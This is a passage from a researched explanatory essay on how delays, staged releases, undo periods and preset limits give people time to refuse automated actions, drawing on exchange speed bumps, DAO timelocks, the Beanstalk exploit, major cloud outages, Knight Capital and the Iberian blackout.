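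A speed bump, which delays incoming orders, changes less. Johnson describes how IEX, an American exchange, delays orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. Whether the delay changes who wins a race depends on whose orders are delayed. Suppose a sniper's order would arrive 12 microseconds after the news and the market maker's cancellation after 20. If both are delayed by 350 microseconds, they arrive after 362 and 370, and the sniper still wins. If only the sniper's order is delayed, the cancellation arrives first.

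A delay is *symmetric* if it applies to everyone and *asymmetric* if it applies only to some orders. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) point out in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* that IEX's seemingly symmetric delay has an exception. IEX does not delay its own updates to customers' "pegged" orders, whose prices automatically follow the wider market. When the market moves, IEX therefore has 350 microseconds to correct these orders before a sniper can reach them.

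American law could have made this delay unworkable, because exchanges have to respect a better price on another exchange only when traders can get that price immediately. When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, it decided that "immediate" could include a very short intentional delay. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*, the delay must be too short to impair "fair and efficient access" to the exchange's prices. A delay long enough for a person to think would be hard to justify under that wording.

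Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, list several speed bumps and proposals. The table compares some of them and the batch auction with the one second a person needs to react.

| Venue or proposal | Delay | Orders that wait | Delays that fit into one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX | 350 microseconds | All, except price updates of pegged orders | about 2,900 |
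| Eurex | 1 or 3 milliseconds | Orders that accept an existing offer | 333 or 1,000 |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | 1–3 milliseconds, at random | All, except large enough orders that add a new offer | 333–1,000 |
| Aequitas NEO, Canada | 3–9 milliseconds | Orders that accept an existing offer | 111–333 |
| Interactive Brokers (proposal) | 10–200 milliseconds | Orders that accept an existing offer | 5–100 |
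| Batch auction (proposal) | up to 100 milliseconds | All | at least 10 |

These delays give one machine time to withdraw an offer before another machine accepts it, but none gives a person time to object. An asymmetric speed bump creates time to refuse a trade, but the market maker's program decides whether to refuse. People may benefit from better prices without having any more say over a trade.

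Longer delays of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Aquilina and colleagues recorded about 150,000 messages per share per day, or roughly five a second while the exchange was open. If the exchange held every message for a minute, a person watching one share would always have about 300 messages waiting and a fifth of a second for each.

### What happened when exchanges added delays

Even for the narrower purpose of protecting market makers, the results are mixed.

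When IEX became an exchange in 2016, it moved shares to the new system in alphabetical order of their trading symbols. Because that order has nothing to do with how a share trades, Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, could fairly compare shares that had moved with shares that hadn't, and found that trading costs fell on average. But IEX had used its delay since 2013, before it was an exchange. In 2016 other exchanges also had to start respecting its prices, which may explain some or all of the improvement.

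Canada's TSX Alpha exchange added a random delay in 2015. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2016) found that the delay helped market makers on Alpha at other people's expense. For example, an investor who wants 10,000 shares might see 5,000 on offer at Alpha and 5,000 at another exchange, and order both halves at once. The other exchange fills its half immediately. A market maker on Alpha sees that trade and cancels its own offer while her order there is still waiting. She then has to buy the remaining 5,000 elsewhere, perhaps at a worse price.

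Chen and colleagues found that after Alpha introduced its delay, costs rose across the whole market for investors who accept existing offers. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a later study that found the change had a neutral or slightly positive effect. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither study can isolate the effect of the delay.

Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, introduced its delay for options on French and German shares in June 2019. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) compares trading in French options before and after. Market makers narrowed the quoted spread on Eurex, which is the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, by 15.9 percent. The effective spread, which reflects the prices people actually paid, fell by only 0.6 percent, so customers saved little. Trading volume fell by 5.1 percent.

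The rival exchange Euronext had no delay, yet trading conditions improved there too. For options that traded on both exchanges, spreads narrowed by 8.5 percent on Eurex and 7.2 percent on Euronext. The quantity on offer at the best price rose by 17.3 percent on Eurex and 23.7 percent on Euronext. Le Moign suggests that fast traders moved to Euronext and competed harder there. But something else might have improved the market for French options on both exchanges. There is some support for this in the options that traded only on Eurex, where Le Moign found fewer signs of fast traders after the delay but no other effect.

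None of these studies shows whether delays make firms spend less on speed, because firms keep that spending secret. Khapko and Zoican therefore ran a laboratory experiment with 56 students. In each of 32 rounds, three students raced one another and a computer market maker for a prize of 100 coins. Before each race, they could spend some of their own coins on speed.

Without a speed bump, students spent 75 percent of the coins they had for buying speed. A symmetric delay made almost no difference, as the arithmetic of the race suggests. An asymmetric delay cut spending by 20 percent, and longer delays cut it further. Most of the spending continued because the students still had to beat one another, even when the market maker had a head start. The delays in the experiment lasted seconds, and professional firms may respond differently. In a theoretical model by Aoyagi (2021), a longer delay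 can increase the demand for speed.

### Would competition remove a delay?

Few exchanges have added speed bumps. Aramian and Comerton-Forde suggest that exchanges may be afraid of losing fast traders, who account for a large share of trading. The worry leads to a broader argument that delays can't survive competition:

1. Exchanges earn much of their income from fast traders.
2. Fast traders prefer exchanges without delays.
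3. Traders can easily move from one exchange to another.
4. An exchange that adds a delay therefore loses more income than it gains.
5. So delays won't last unless every exchange has to accept them.

Good evidence from the United States supports the first premise. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) estimate that the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from fast data and from letting traders place computers next to the exchanges' own. The fee for an ordinary trade averaged only a hundredth of a cent per share for each side. The Eurex results support the second premise, though Le Moign could measure the presence of fast traders only indirectly.

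American rules make the third premise largely true, since they let any exchange trade any listed share and require exchanges to respect one another's best prices. But if other investors can join an exchange as easily as fast traders can leave it, the fourth premise is weaker. In the model of Budish and colleagues, if only one exchange introduced batch auctions, it would attract all the trading, because its market makers would no longer lose money to snipers and could offer better prices. The exchange could then charge for the improvement.

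An exchange that switched to batch auctions would not keep its advantage for long, because its rivals would copy it. Suppose three exchanges each earn $100 million a year from selling speed. One switches to batch auctions and earns $800 million a year while it is alone. If the others copy it after a month, it has earned about $67 million. After that, competition drives its fees down to nothing, and it has also lost the $100 million a year from selling speed. All three exchanges do better if none of them switches.

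The conclusion is therefore still partly right, but for a different reason. Exchanges may avoid a better design because it would work and others would copy it, not because their customers would leave. A regulator wouldn't necessarily have to force every exchange to change. Budish and colleagues suggest protecting the first exchange to adopt the design from imitation for a while. In the example, two years of protection would be worth $1.6 billion, as much as sixteen years of selling speed.

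IEX adopted a delay voluntarily and kept it, which contradicts the claim that competition always removes delays. But Aramian and Comerton-Forde put its share of trading at only 2.1 percent, so it did not come to dominate the market. IEX's experience is a weak test of the batch-auction model, because its delay mainly protects pegged orders.

Eurex is a stronger counterexample because it is a major exchange. It began with a trial and by February 2022 had extended the delay to all its options on shares and share indexes. Its share of trading in French options stayed close to half throughout 2019. Eurex had a particular reason to try a delay. Much options trading happened privately, outside its order book, and it hoped that better-protected market makers would bring some of it back. It also didn't give up the race for speed altogether, since its fastest firms still answer price messages within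 microseconds.

Aquis, a European exchange, went further in 2016 and banned firms that trade with their own money from accepting existing offers, which in effect made the delay infinite for those firms. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a study in which spreads on Aquis fell by 11 percent, with no harm to other exchanges. WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* reports that some exchanges that had objected to IEX's approval later planned speed bumps of their own.

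The argument is wrong as a general claim. An exchange can keep a delay of a few milliseconds if it attracts enough market makers and ordinary investors to make up for the fast traders it loses. A delay long enough for people to react is harder to keep, because an investor who has to wait a minute for a trade can't know what the price will be by then. The closest example is the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown during the 2010 Flash Crash, which may only have sent sell orders to other exchanges.

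## Waiting periods, staged releases and undoing

Many automatic actions, unlike share trades, lose little by waiting. A computer network can usually adopt a new setting tomorrow, and a shared fund can pay out on Thursday instead of Tuesday. The delay can be long enough for people to read a proposal, ask somebody about it and object.

### Waiting between a vote and its execution

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. It can also run programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Some of these programs let people change the rules by vote, usually with one vote for each token they own, and anyone can buy tokens. The group of voters is called a *DAO*, or decentralised autonomous organisation. When a vote passes, the program carries out the decision itself, so a vote to send all the money to one account can take effect within seconds.

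Many DAOs therefore put a *timelock* between the vote and its execution. Suppose a proposal to change a lending program passes at noon on Monday. The timelock stores the exact code of the change and keeps it from running until noon on Wednesday. In the meantime, anyone can read the code. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money, and in some DAOs a small group can cancel it. If nobody cancels it, the change goes ahead, so silence counts as consent here too.

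Withdrawing is a weak form of refusal, because it protects only the person who withdraws, and only if the program has enough money to pay them. If the program has taken $50 million in deposits and lent out $40 million, it can pay only the first $10 million of withdrawals. The other depositors may be stuck when the change takes effect, even if they understood the danger in time.

A timelock can also give people time to bargain. In July 2024, voters at Compound, a lending DAO, narrowly agreed to hand about $24 million of its tokens to a group led by a trader known as Humpy. Opponents called it a raid. The timelock delayed the transfer for two days, and in that time the two sides struck a deal and the backers dropped the proposal.

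A delay works only once someone has switched it on. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) describes how an attacker with enough votes could have taken over Maker, another large lending system. The researchers warned Maker about this on 7 February 2020, and warned it again on 18 February that an attacker might be able to borrow the votes. Maker activated a 24-hour delay three days later.

### Results that stand unless somebody disputes them

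Blockchains such as Ethereum are slow and expensive, so systems called *rollups* process transactions elsewhere and post the results to the main chain. An *optimistic* rollup treats each result as correct unless somebody disputes it within a *challenge period*, which lasts about a week on the largest rollups.

Suppose the rollup's operator posts a result in which Ann owns 500 coins, though she owns 5. The operator also has to publish the underlying transactions, so a watcher can rerun them and get 5. The watcher puts down a deposit and disputes the result. The watcher's program and the operator's then compare their calculations at the halfway point, narrow the disagreement to one half, and repeat. For a calculation of a billion steps, about 30 rounds are enough to find the one step where they differ. The main chain runs that step, and whoever got it wrong loses their deposit.

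A watcher's program can find the error quickly, so the week is mainly a safeguard in case the watcher's computer breaks down or an attacker floods the main chain to keep a dispute out. It also gives people time to repair the dispute software if it turns out to be faulty. Because of this safeguard, honest users have to wait a week to move their coins back to the main chain, unless a dealer pays them earlier for a fee.

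One honest watcher is enough, whereas opponents of a DAO proposal may need a majority. If five watchers are each offline a tenth of the time, independently, all five are offline at once 1/100,000 of the time. But if they run the same software, one bug can stop them all. Watching also costs money, and watchers rarely find anything, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

Even an attentive watcher needs a way to dispute the result. OP Mainnet, one of the largest optimistic rollups, made users wait seven days for withdrawals but gave outsiders no working way to dispute a result until June 2024. Before then, users had to trust its operators to step in if a result was wrong.

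### The day before the Beanstalk theft

Beanstalk, which was governed by its users' votes, issued a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. On 17 April 2022, after a one-day waiting period, an attacker used a vote to drain Beanstalk's funds.

Ordinary Beanstalk proposals had to wait seven days, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that an emergency function let voters act after 24 hours if about two thirds of the votes were in favour.

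The attacker submitted the proposal and waited out the 24 hours. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes it as an apparently innocent donation to Ukraine that hid what the code would do. LancerShield lists the donation and the malicious transfer as two separate proposals. In both accounts, a reader who relied on the description would have seen a good cause.

At about 12:24 UTC on the 17th, the attacker took out a *flash loan* of roughly $1 billion. A flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction, or the whole transaction fails and has no effect, so the lender runs little risk and asks for no security. The attacker used the money to acquire 79 percent of the votes, according to Halborn's *Explained*, then approved the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the damage at about $182 million and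 the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

*SoK* also reports that the attacker could execute the proposal immediately. This is consistent with the 24-hour wait, because the wait came before the vote. During the wait, people could still have objected, but they saw a proposal that didn't yet have the votes to pass, and once it did, they had no time left to object.

If the same 24-hour wait had come after the vote, anyone watching would have seen that an unknown account had approved a proposal with 79 percent of the votes. That is far easier to notice than a flaw in the code, though somebody would still have needed the power to cancel the proposal. If the rules had also required the voter to keep her tokens for that day, a flash loan would have been useless, even with nobody watching. An attacker rich enough to buy the tokens could still have waited out the day, and only people could have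 stopped her.

The day also ran from Saturday to Easter Sunday, when fewer people were likely to be watching. The people who knew the system best had missed its weakness, which Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own account, calls "previously-unknown". The security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk, but later said publicly that the exploited code differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed this, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. In either case, a longer wait would have helped only if somebody had used it to read the code again.

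### Releasing to a few machines first

With a timelock, people can see what a change will do before it takes effect. A staged release applies the change to a few machines first, so people can see what it does there before it reaches the rest. For example, a company with 10,000 machines might send a change to 1 percent of them at noon, 10 percent at 1 p.m. and all of them at 2 p.m., unless somebody stops it.

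| Fault becomes visible | Machines already reached | Time left before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| after 20 minutes | 100 (1 percent) | 40 minutes |
| after 90 minutes | 1,000 (10 percent) | 30 minutes |
| after 3 hours | 10,000 (100 percent) | none |

The last column shows the refusal window. If staff need 45 minutes to understand the fault and stop the release, the first fault reaches 10 percent of the machines and the second reaches all of them. The pause between stages therefore has to be long enough for a fault to appear and for people to respond to it.

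The first group also has to be large and varied enough to reveal the fault. If a change crashes one machine in 1,000 at random, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the first 100 will crash. Even with the first 1,000, the chance is 37 percent. A fault that affects only old computers will stay hidden as long as the early groups contain only new ones.

Often no person decides whether a release should continue. At Cloudflare, each team chooses beforehand which measurements count as success, how fast to proceed and what to do if something fails. New software goes first to employees, then to non-paying customers, and then to everyone else. If a measurement looks bad, the system automatically restores the old version and can alert the team (Cloudflare, 2026).

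For crashes and error messages, this is better than asking a person, because a program can react within seconds at any hour. But it can react only to what somebody has chosen to measure. If the hosting company released its account-deletion program in stages, every measurement would look healthy, because the deletions would free disk space without causing errors. The school would notice its missing files only at the next exam.

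### What happened without stages

In four large outages in 2024 and 2025, a faulty change reached most of a network before anyone could stop it. All three companies involved already released their software in stages, but they sent settings and data by a faster route.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the software went first to the company's own machines and then to early adopters, and that customers could stay one or two versions behind. Files describing new kinds of attack bypassed both the staged release and the customers' option to delay. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released such a file with an error that crashed Windows. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then the file had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft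 figure cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

The file required the software to read a 21st value, but the software supplied only 20. A checking program passed the file because that program was also written for 21 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software had never had to read it. Several successful releases had made the system seem safer than it was. Releasing the new file to even a few ordinary machines would probably have exposed the error by crashing them.

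Google Cloud, which rents out computing services, released a new feature region by region from 29 May 2025, according to a Google report that its customer Ventrata republished in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The staged release revealed no fault because the new code ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy data. On 12 June, somebody entered such data with blank fields. The data spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program that checks incoming requests. Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten, but needed 40 minutes to finish switching off the feature everywhere.

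Cloudflare's staff took much longer to find the cause of their outage on 18 November 2025. Every five minutes, Cloudflare's system rebuilt a data file used to recognise automated visitors and sent it to the whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). After a database change, the file grew too large for the programs that read it, and they failed. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. But the engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. They didn't stop the bad files until 14:24.

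A gradual change had helped to mislead them. Cloudflare was updating its database a few machines at a time, so the file came out good or bad depending on which machine produced it, and the network kept recovering and failing again. A staged release normally helps with diagnosis because only the machines with the change fail. Here, though, each new file went to every server at once, so there was no healthy group to compare with.

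The outage of 5 December, which Cloudflare's staff reversed within 24 minutes, affected customers who account for about 28 percent of the web traffic the company handles. Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect against a serious security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't work with this change, so engineers turned the tool off. They released that second change instantly because the tool had no effect on customers. Turning it off triggered an error that had been in the code, unnoticed, for years.

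The table measures each time from the start of the trouble. It includes a later Cloudflare outage, in February 2026, which spread more slowly.

| Outage | Spread | Detection | Faulty change stopped or reversed | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million machines within 78 minutes | — | 78 minutes | about 99 percent of machines after ten days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | seconds | within 2 minutes | 40 minutes | up to about 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region |
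| Cloudflare, November 2025 | a new file every 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes | mostly after 3 hours, fully after 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | about 1 minute | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | a quarter of the addresses at risk in 50 minutes | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

Suppose each company had released its change in stages of 1, 10 and 100 percent, an hour apart. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty update, so about 850,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Google's engineers acted within the first hour, so they would have stopped their fault at 1 percent. Cloudflare's engineers took more than two hours in November, so the bad file would still have reached everyone unless a program had stopped the release when the automated test failed after three minutes.

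### Whether the new delays have held

CrowdStrike now releases these files to successively larger groups and waits after each release to collect data. Customers can update test machines before critical ones, or stay on a particular version. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the software can also detect repeated crashes and put itself into a safe mode. The account doesn't mention any faulty file that these safeguards caught, so it doesn't show how well the delay works. Microsoft requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). That should at least make the delay hard to abandon quietly and prevent members from gaining a competitive advantage by skipping it.

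Google promised to copy data worldwide in stages, with enough time between them to detect problems, even where the business wants the copies to match almost instantly. It also froze changes to the affected system until repairs were complete. The report on the outage came out two days afterward, too early to show whether Google kept its promise.

Cloudflare announced similar plans after November 2025, but hadn't finished them when the December outage happened, and the work to complete them contributed to another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Staff had been doing this by hand, which was risky. The new program was meant to request only the addresses awaiting removal, but its request was badly formed, so it received all the addresses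 and began deleting them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that work meant to improve reliability helped cause the failure.

The program withdrew the blocks of addresses on its list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours. The slow pace gave the engineer time to save about three quarters of the blocks, but nobody had designed it as a staged release with checks along the way.

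In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the programme, and that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The second claim is a prediction, though a plausible one. The evidence that engineers use staged releases is better, since one Cloudflare system went through more than 50 of them in a week.

### Undoing as a longer refusal window

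Making an action easy to undo lengthens the refusal window by moving the point of no return later. If the hosting company had kept deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days, the engineer could have restored the school's files by pressing a button when she got off the phone.

The bin would help less if she never saw the message. The school used the account once a year and it had been inactive for eleven months, so the next exam was about a month away. A 30-day bin might delete the files just before anyone missed them. The undo period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the harm, which here means a month or two.

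Restoring a setting is easy if the old value still exists. In February 2026, many Cloudflare customers could restore their addresses by pressing a switch once the company told them how. For about 300 blocks of addresses, the faulty program had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to send those settings back to every machine. They finished at 23:03, almost four hours after the first customers began restoring their addresses.

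The machines also have to be able to receive the correction. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the bad file protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it, but the crashed ones kept restarting and crashing. The change had taken seconds to apply to each machine, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* reports that people had to repair each one by hand and were still at work four days later. If each repair took fifteen minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work.

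An outage can also disable the tools for ending it. In November and December, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from reaching some of the tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a service that had failed. Google couldn't post its first public notice for about an hour because its outage had taken down its status page.

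Other people may have come to rely on the result or the service in the meantime. When Google's programs restarted in its larger regions, they all requested data at once and overloaded the database they shared, so engineers had to slow the restart. GitLab, a service for software developers that runs partly on Google Cloud, was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025). GitLab's service returned after Google restored its settings, but this could not make up for the time users had lost.

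Money is hardest to recover once no one has the power to reverse the transfer. American exchanges could cancel trades after the 2010 Flash Crash because they knew both sides of each trade and had authority over them. Beanstalk's developers had no such authority over the thief, so the chance to refuse ended with the theft. CryptoNewz (2022) reported that the thief sent the stolen funds through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from.

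Undoing an action is a good substitute for refusing it when the operator has kept the old state, can still reach the machines and reverses the action before others have built on the result. Permanently deleting a file or paying a stranger doesn't meet these conditions, so a waiting period has to come first.

### Fixes that can't wait

Security companies object that a delay leaves customers open to attack. Cloudflare refreshed its file on automated visitors every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and CrowdStrike built its fast route for the same reason. If criminals are already using a flaw, a delay gives them more time to use it.

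Whether waiting is worth it depends on how fast the attack is going. Suppose a fix for 10,000 machines has one chance in 500 of crashing every machine that receives it. Releasing it to all of them at once costs 20 crashed machines on average. With hourly stages, and a crash that staff notice and stop within the first hour, it costs only 0.2. But the machines that are still waiting stay exposed, 99 percent of them for the first hour and 90 percent for the second. If attackers could break into *a* machines an hour with no fix in place, the staged release costs on average

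*0.2 + (0.99 + 0.90) × a = 0.2 + 1.89a*

If a break-in is as bad as a crash, the staged release is better as long as attackers break into fewer than about 10 machines an hour. At 50 an hour, staging would harm about 95 machines, and releasing at once is clearly better. But even an urgent fix can often wait twenty minutes, and stages of ten minutes instead of an hour would reduce the harm to about 16 machines. That is better than either hour-long stages or releasing at once, provided that a program or a person can spot the crash within ten minutes.

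For the remaining cases, an operator can keep an emergency route that skips or shortens the wait. Cloudflare's "break glass" procedures let staff get special access in an emergency. After the outages, the company prepared backup access to 18 important services, made the emergency tools more widely available and rehearsed their use with more than 200 people. This should make the next repair faster, but it also lets more people act without the usual checks.

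The greater risk is that people start to use the emergency route for ordinary work because it is quicker. CrowdStrike's file of July 2024 was a routine release meant to collect data on possible new attack methods, and nothing in the company's account suggests that it had to reach every customer that night. Cloudflare used its instant route in December to turn off a testing tool that customers never saw, while it released the urgent protection gradually. Beanstalk's emergency function was meant for rapid repairs, but its code checked only the time elapsed and the votes, so it could also be used for theft.

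An emergency route therefore needs a condition that ordinary work can't easily meet. For example, an operator could require a second person to confirm that an attack is under way, and have somebody review each use the next day. Even then, the change should reach a few machines first, if only for some minutes. Cloudflare's December outage began with an off switch, which engineers tend to trust because it only turns something off.

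## Decisions made in advance: risk limits, relays and load shedding

Urgent software fixes can usually wait ten minutes, but a protective relay has milliseconds to open a breaker, and a trading program that waits for approval is too slow to compete. People can control such machines only by deciding beforehand what the machines may do.

For example, the hosting company could set an *advance limit* that lets its program delete only accounts unused for 14 months, and at most 20 of them a day. The school logs in every 12 months, so the program would never delete its account, whether or not the engineer was on the phone.

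The engineer then refuses a whole class of deletions at once, and she can take a week to decide and ask colleagues which customers come back once a year. But she has to choose the 14-month cutoff without seeing the cases it will apply to. A customer who returns every two years would lose everything without anyone having looked at the account first.

The daily maximum protects against mistakes she didn't think of. If the program goes wrong on a Friday evening and staff notice on Monday morning, it will have deleted at most 80 accounts.

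### Limits on a trading firm's orders

The SEC adopted its market access rule for American brokers, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires a broker's systems to reject an order before it reaches an exchange if its price or size is out of range, if it seems to duplicate earlier orders, or if it would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold.

Suppose a share costs $50, and a firm allows at most 10,000 shares per order and $5 million in total. If somebody types an order for a million shares by mistake, the per-order limit stops it. A faulty program that keeps ordering 100 shares at a time never exceeds that limit, so only the $5 million limit stops it, after 1,000 orders.

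Many firms also have a *kill switch*, which cancels all their waiting orders and blocks new ones. A limit can trigger it automatically. If a person has to press it, the firm keeps sending orders until she notices that something is wrong and presses it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the day. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

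The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning. Knight had written code for the programme and added it to its order router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, an on-off marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and never tested whether the function still worked.

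From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of the eight servers at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The staged release didn't expose the mistake, presumably because no order carried the flag until the programme opened.

At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems began e-mailing a group of staff. The messages named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and 97 of them went out before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Those 89 minutes, with no money yet at risk, were by far the best chance to refuse.

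After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would probably have let nearly all the orders through.

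Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. They couldn't quickly tell where the position came from, because the account held several kinds of trade. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account did have a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together these positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the program in about one second. A limit that tight might also have interrupted ordinary trading, but even a limit of $200 million would have stopped the program within a minute and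 a half.

Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old Power Peg code began to run there too. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, because the technicians could have done that without understanding the fault.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since it already had one for some strategies of one trading group. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

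### Why a power grid can't wait

Knight could have stopped trading at any moment. The shares it held might have lost value, but the position would have stopped growing while people worked out what had happened. That makes stopping a fairly good safe holding state. Some holding states last only a while, as when an aircraft circles an airport until its fuel runs low.

A running power grid has no safe state in which it can wait for a person to decide. Power stations have to supply what customers use at every moment, and a shortfall of even a few seconds can bring the grid down. Switching everything off isn't safe either, because hospitals and telephones need electricity and restarting a whole country's grid takes hours.

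When a large power station fails, the grid's remaining generators briefly cover the shortfall with the energy stored in their heavy spinning parts. In Europe, these generators normally turn in step to produce alternating current at 50 hertz (cycles per second). As they give up energy, they slow down and the frequency falls.

How fast it falls depends on the *inertia constant*, the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply the whole grid from their stored energy alone. Call it *H*, and call the share of power lost *p*. Each second, the shortfall uses up a share *p/H* of the stored energy. The energy depends on the square of the speed, so losing 2 percent of the energy costs only about 1 percent of the speed. The frequency *f* therefore falls by about half that share each second:

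*rate of fall = p × f / (2 × H)*

If a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 10 percent of its power, its frequency falls at 0.1 × 50 / (2 × 4), or 0.625 hertz per second. At that rate, it falls by 1 hertz in 1.6 seconds.

| Power lost | Inertia constant | Rate of fall | Time to lose 1 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4 seconds | 0.125 hertz per second | 8 seconds |
| 10 percent | 4 seconds | 0.625 hertz per second | 1.6 seconds |
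| 10 percent | 2 seconds | 1.25 hertz per second | 0.8 seconds |
| 30 percent | 4 seconds | 1.875 hertz per second | 0.5 seconds |

These are the initial rates, because other power stations soon raise their output automatically. According to the German university FAU (2025), European rules require the first automatic response to begin within 2 seconds and allow up to 30 seconds for its full effect. In the second row of the table, the grid's frequency may fall by more than a hertz before that response starts.

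The remaining way to restore the balance is to cut demand. *Load shedding* automatically disconnects groups of customers when the frequency falls to preset levels. Suppose relays cut off 5 percent of demand at 49 hertz and another 5 percent at 48.8. After the loss of 10 percent of supply, the frequency reaches 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. The first cut halves the shortfall, so the frequency falls half as fast and reaches 48.8 hertz 0.64 seconds later, when the second cut stops the fall.

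A person with 2.24 seconds could barely react, let alone choose which towns should lose power. But engineers and officials can argue months beforehand about which districts should be cut off first and how to spare the hospitals.

Load shedding can't cover every loss. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, describes how a broken wire disabled a major power line and generation in one area then fell unexpectedly. Over the next couple of minutes, other lines overloaded. When one of them disconnected, the area's last two links to the grid followed. Load shedding started, but the area had far too little power of its own and collapsed immediately. If a cut-off area loses 60 percent of its supply, the formula gives a fall of one hertz in about a quarter of a second, a short time even for relays.

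### The Iberian blackout, second by second

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage was too high, a problem that load shedding is not designed to correct. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of a 49-member panel's ten-month investigation.

Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how this works for non-engineers. Coils and capacitors on the grid take in energy and return it twice in every cycle. Engineers call this *reactive power* and say that coils absorb it, which lowers the voltage, while capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A heavily loaded power line behaves like a coil and a lightly loaded one like a capacitor. Operators can connect large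 coils, called shunt reactors, to lower the voltage.

About half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to swing back and forth. The first episode started at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. Investigators traced it to the controls of a renewable power plant. In the second, from 12:19 to about 12:22, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern operators knew well.

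Operators followed a joint Spanish and French procedure and calmed both. They reduced exports to France, disconnected some shunt reactors and reconnected power lines to strengthen the network. Bialek counts ten lines, and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts eleven. All three measures raised the voltage. With lower exports and more lines to share the power, each line carried less and so behaved more like a capacitor. The voltage was still within its limits.

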